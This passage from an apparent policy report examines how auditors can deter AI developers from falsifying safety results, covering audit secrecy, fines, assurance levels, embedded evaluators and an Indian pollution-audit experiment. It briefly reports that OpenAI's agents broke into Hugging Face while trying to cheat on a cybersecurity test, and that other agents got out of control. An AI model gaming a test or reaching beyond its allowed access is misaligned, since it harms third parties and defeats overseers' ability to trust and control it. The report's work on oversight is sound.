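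| Detection rate if strong | Detection rate if weak | Average | Deterrence if the auditor stays silent | Deterrence if it always publishes the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 55% | Always | Half of the time |
| 80% | 10% | 45% | Never | Half of the time |

An auditor should therefore stay silent when the average is high enough to deter falsification and publish when it isn't. It has to decide which to do before it tests the detector, because if it publishes only good results, developers will take its silence as a sign that the detector is weak.

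### What secrecy costs

Secret tests can be unfair to honest developers. A developer that fails can't tell whether the questions were sound, and one that wants to comply may not know what to work on. Private questions also give developers that have taken the test often an advantage over newcomers. A company that has submitted ten models could have recorded about a third of the 10,000-question bank described above.

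Secrecy also makes it harder to check the auditor. An auditor with a private schedule could spare a favoured developer or quietly skip expensive checks. To prevent this, the auditor could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the schedule at the start of the year and the schedule itself at the end. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the dates if the auditor first adds a long random code to the file, but any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint. Outsiders could then confirm that the auditor had kept to its original dates, though not that it had chosen them fairly or done the checks well.

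Leaks can make secrecy worse than publication. If a developer obtains the four private dates in the earlier example, it can falsify the other eight reports without being caught, just as it could if the auditor had published the dates. But the auditor thinks its checks protect all twelve reports, and competitors without the dates are at a disadvantage.

For written reports, the auditor can avoid this danger by holding a public lottery after each report arrives. Then there is no schedule to leak, and the developer has to commit to a report before anyone knows whether the auditor will check it. A live AI service is harder to audit this way, because the auditor can't go back and query yesterday's model. The auditor could instead ask users for records of their conversations on a randomly chosen past date, if enough users had kept them.

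## Rules, access and independence in audits of AI developers

So far, this report has assumed that an auditor can choose the penalty and the audit rate. For AI developers, lawmakers have capped the penalty, and almost nobody has set an audit rate. At the end of 2026, most outside testing of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, is voluntary. The developer chooses the evaluator, supplies the data and decides how much the evaluator may see.

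### Fines for false safety claims

Since August 2026, Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent offences. These offences include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information and refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate. Article 92 allows but doesn't require the Commission to evaluate models, either itself or through independent experts.

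California's frontier AI law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law also bars false statements, except those made in good faith, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

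| Rule | Starts | Maximum penalty | Must anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but the Commission may |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No independent audit required |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | No independent audit required |
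| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Large developers must hire an auditor every year |
| White House accord | September 2026 | None | Only a voluntary pledge |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins. The software distributor Carahsoft writes that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days.

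The Illinois law requires one audit a year but sets no minimum for how often an audit must catch a lie. If a lie is worth $50 million to a developer and the fine is $1 million, an audit would have to expose the lie 98% of the time to deter it. The audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the developer writes the framework. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised and still not notice that the developer had trained the model on the test questions.

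Some falsification may not break these laws. A developer that trains a model on the test and then reports its score of 93% has reported the score correctly, though the report could still be misleading, depending on what the developer claims the score shows. A developer that leaves out one of six results faces greater legal risk under the European wording, which covers incomplete information.

AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, provides for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. A register would help a regulator keep track of auditors, but it wouldn't require developers to hire one.

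The White House accord is looser still, with no fine for a developer that breaks it. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed it in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

### What a 3% fine deters

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion. The largest fine under Article 101 is then $1.2 billion. If there is a 20% chance that anyone exposes a falsified report, and exposure also takes away whatever the developer gained from it, the deterrence condition from earlier gives the largest gain that the fine can deter:

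0.2 × $1.2 billion / (1 − 0.2) = $0.3 billion

A developer that stands to gain more than $0.3 billion would do better on average by falsifying its submission. If it could keep the gain after being exposed, for example because it had already sold the model for a year, the threshold would be $0.24 billion. Both figures assume the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a third of that, the $0.3 billion threshold would fall to $0.1 billion.

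The American fines deter much less. With the same chance of exposure, a $1 million fine deters falsification worth up to $250,000, and a $3 million fine deters up to $750,000. California counts each violation separately, so a developer that made many false statements would pay more, but matching the European fine would take 1,200 violations at the maximum fine.

Better detection helps more than a higher fine here. Doubling the fine to 6% of turnover would double the limit from $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion. Raising the chance of exposure from 20% to 50% instead would quadruple the limit to $1.2 billion.

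Exposure costs a developer more than the fine. If falsification secured a release worth $5 billion and had a 20% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the developer $20 billion to deter it. The fine would account for $1.2 billion of that, and the rest would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits and damage to the company's standing with investors and staff. Volkswagen's losses of more than €30 billion show that such sums are possible. The cost of the falsification adds little to deterrence, because if the developer spends $20 million on it, the $0.3 billion limit rises by only $25 million.

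AI developers do face some of these other consequences. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after several incidents in which the company's AI agents got out of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and investors in a listed company can sue if it misleads them. But nobody has yet measured what an AI developer loses when outsiders catch it falsifying a safety result, and Meta's embarrassment over Llama 4 concerned a leaderboard rather than a safety test.

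### How far an auditor can rule out deception

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts from the developer without checking.

At the first level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mostly about a particular system. The paper describes this as the best practice as of January 2026 and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. The auditor takes even less for granted at AAL-3, but can rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

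AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. A developer that passes an audit at either of the two lower levels may therefore still have falsified something important, and the auditor has to allow for that when interpreting the result. The paper recommends that companies and philanthropists fund research into AAL-3 and AAL-4, and that the leading developers take part in early trials.

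It also asks for protections relevant to falsification. Auditors should choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and should protect their criteria from gaming. Conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change, which would catch some developers that alter a model after approval. Standard contract terms should stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three non-profit groups that test frontier models and would gain work and access if its proposals were adopted. This interest doesn't make the proposals wrong. The groups have since had a chance to learn how much of this access developers will grant.

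### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

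The investigation of that incident showed how thin outside scrutiny could be. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a human's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

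In October, Anthropic announced its first arrangement to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Six METR employees received desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can remove certain kinds of information. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what outsiders could publish.

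OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower and differ between evaluators.

| Arrangement | Scale | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Its findings, minus redactions that it can challenge in public |
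| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions whose effect it can explain |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

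Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Publishing the requests and refusals is a sensible response to selective disclosure, because if OpenAI withholds an evaluation, readers will at least know it exists, provided Transluce knew to ask for it.

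METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI already knows which run METR will examine and has agreed on what METR can see, so the arrangement resembles an audit whose dates are announced in advance. The assessment would not cover falsified records from another run.

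Critics have focused on contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and that no evaluator can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

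Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters most for altered or missing incident records, which an auditor can hardly check without talking to staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it may disclose any refusal to confirm. So if an engineer described a deleted incident record that Apollo couldn't verify independently, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by refusing to confirm them, but Apollo could still disclose the refusal.

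Staff also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety employees before it announced the programme. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, such dismissals can make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

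### What an inside view revealed

METR's work at Anthropic has already shown what access can add. To review a February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Nearly all of this material was Anthropic's own account of itself. Later that year, METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees. This second project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began before they arrived.

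Part of that work concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. There, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

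In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public statement was arguably true, and Anthropic gave METR the version that qualified it, which a developer trying to deceive its evaluator would have been unlikely to do. But anyone who read only the public version would have been too confident. An outsider couldn't have discovered this with any of the statistical tests described earlier, because the gap was between two documents, only one of which was public.

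The public still can't check METR's conclusions properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

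Commercial confidentiality is a reasonable concern, but redactions leave readers depending on METR's honesty and judgment instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic decides what to withhold, whereas the scoring intermediary discussed earlier makes that decision itself, and a company with something to hide could also give good commercial reasons for redacting it. METR can say when a redaction affected its conclusions, which limits the damage, but readers can't judge for themselves how large the effect was.

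The evaluators publish findings, but the developer still decides what to release. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) says that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to be sure of improving safety, and so far auditors' main sanction is publicity.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

An evaluator that depends on a developer may prefer not to find problems. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and tokens (computing credit for using the models), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. It received funding commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Transluce is also not taking payment from OpenAI, except that OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

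Other arrangements are closer to ordinary consulting. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the company. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it also has a partnership to lose. Goodfire's work for OpenAI mainly supports OpenAI's own researchers, so it is better seen as technical help than as an audit.

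The best evidence on whether such ties matter comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

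The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group continued as before. In the other, the experiment changed the auditor's situation in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant no longer paid them.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
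- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true figure was. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives were more to blame than the individual auditors.

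The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average across the pollutants measured, mostly because the plants with the highest readings cut theirs. These plants were most at risk from a regulator that now received accurate figures.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without repeat checks might have achieved much less, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee can still save effort by inventing readings. An AI regulator that copied only the cheapest change couldn't count on the same result.

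### Few auditors and few firms

The main argument for random assignment still applies to frontier AI, even though it has only a handful of developers and evaluators, while Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Suppose an audit contract is worth $2 million a year and there are four qualified evaluators. If developers drop any evaluator that reports problems, an evaluator that reports them honestly loses next year's $2 million. Under random assignment, it has a one in four chance of getting next year's contract whatever it reports, so it loses nothing by being honest. The same would be true with only two evaluators.

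Having few audits is a bigger problem for the repeat checks. If a second team repeats a fifth of all audits, an evaluator that carries out 30 a year will almost certainly have at least one repeated. With three audits a year, the chance is only 49%. The authority could instead repeat every audit, which is affordable when there are few, but each repeat requires a second qualified team.

Repeat checks are also easier to interpret for chimney emissions than for AI models. Two honest teams measuring emissions with the same instrument should get similar readings, allowing for changes at the plant. Tests of a model for dangerous capabilities depend so much on elicitation that even honest teams may get very different results. A mismatch between two model evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the first evaluator went easy on the developer.

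Specialisation also makes it harder for a regulator to assign evaluators. SecureBio works on biological risks, and Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers. A regulator could draw lots among evaluators with the same speciality, but some subjects may have only one. Developers would also worry about their secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for its competitors. If evaluators were assigned by lot and each eventually worked with every developer, developers would have a stronger reason to withhold or redact information.

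Paying auditors from a central pool solves less in AI than it did in Gujarat, because several evaluators already refuse developers' money. But they still depend on developers for access. An evaluator that specialises in frontier models can't do its work if the few companies that build them shut it out, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to renew the evaluator's access. The equivalent of the central pool would be a right of access that the developer can't withdraw, with somebody else deciding which evaluators use it.

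The Gujarat regulator also had power over the plants and could even close them. Without that threat, accurate reports might not have reduced pollution. An AI developer that gets a bad report under a voluntary agreement faces the reactions of its customers, investors and the press, which may matter a great deal after an incident and very little otherwise.

Governments could run the assessments themselves. With only about five frontier developers, this might be faster and more independent than building a private profession, as the Institute for Security and Technology suggests. OpenAI already works with American and British government testers, in what its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes as testing partnerships. Government testers don't need a developer's fees, but they too depend on its goodwill if it can refuse them access.

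Some existing laws could support something closer to the Gujarat system. In Illinois, large developers will have to hire an auditor anyway, so the state could amend the law to choose the auditor for them and have a second team repeat some of the work. In Europe, the Commission could start without a new law, because it can already appoint its own experts, and a developer that refuses them access to a model risks the 3% fine.
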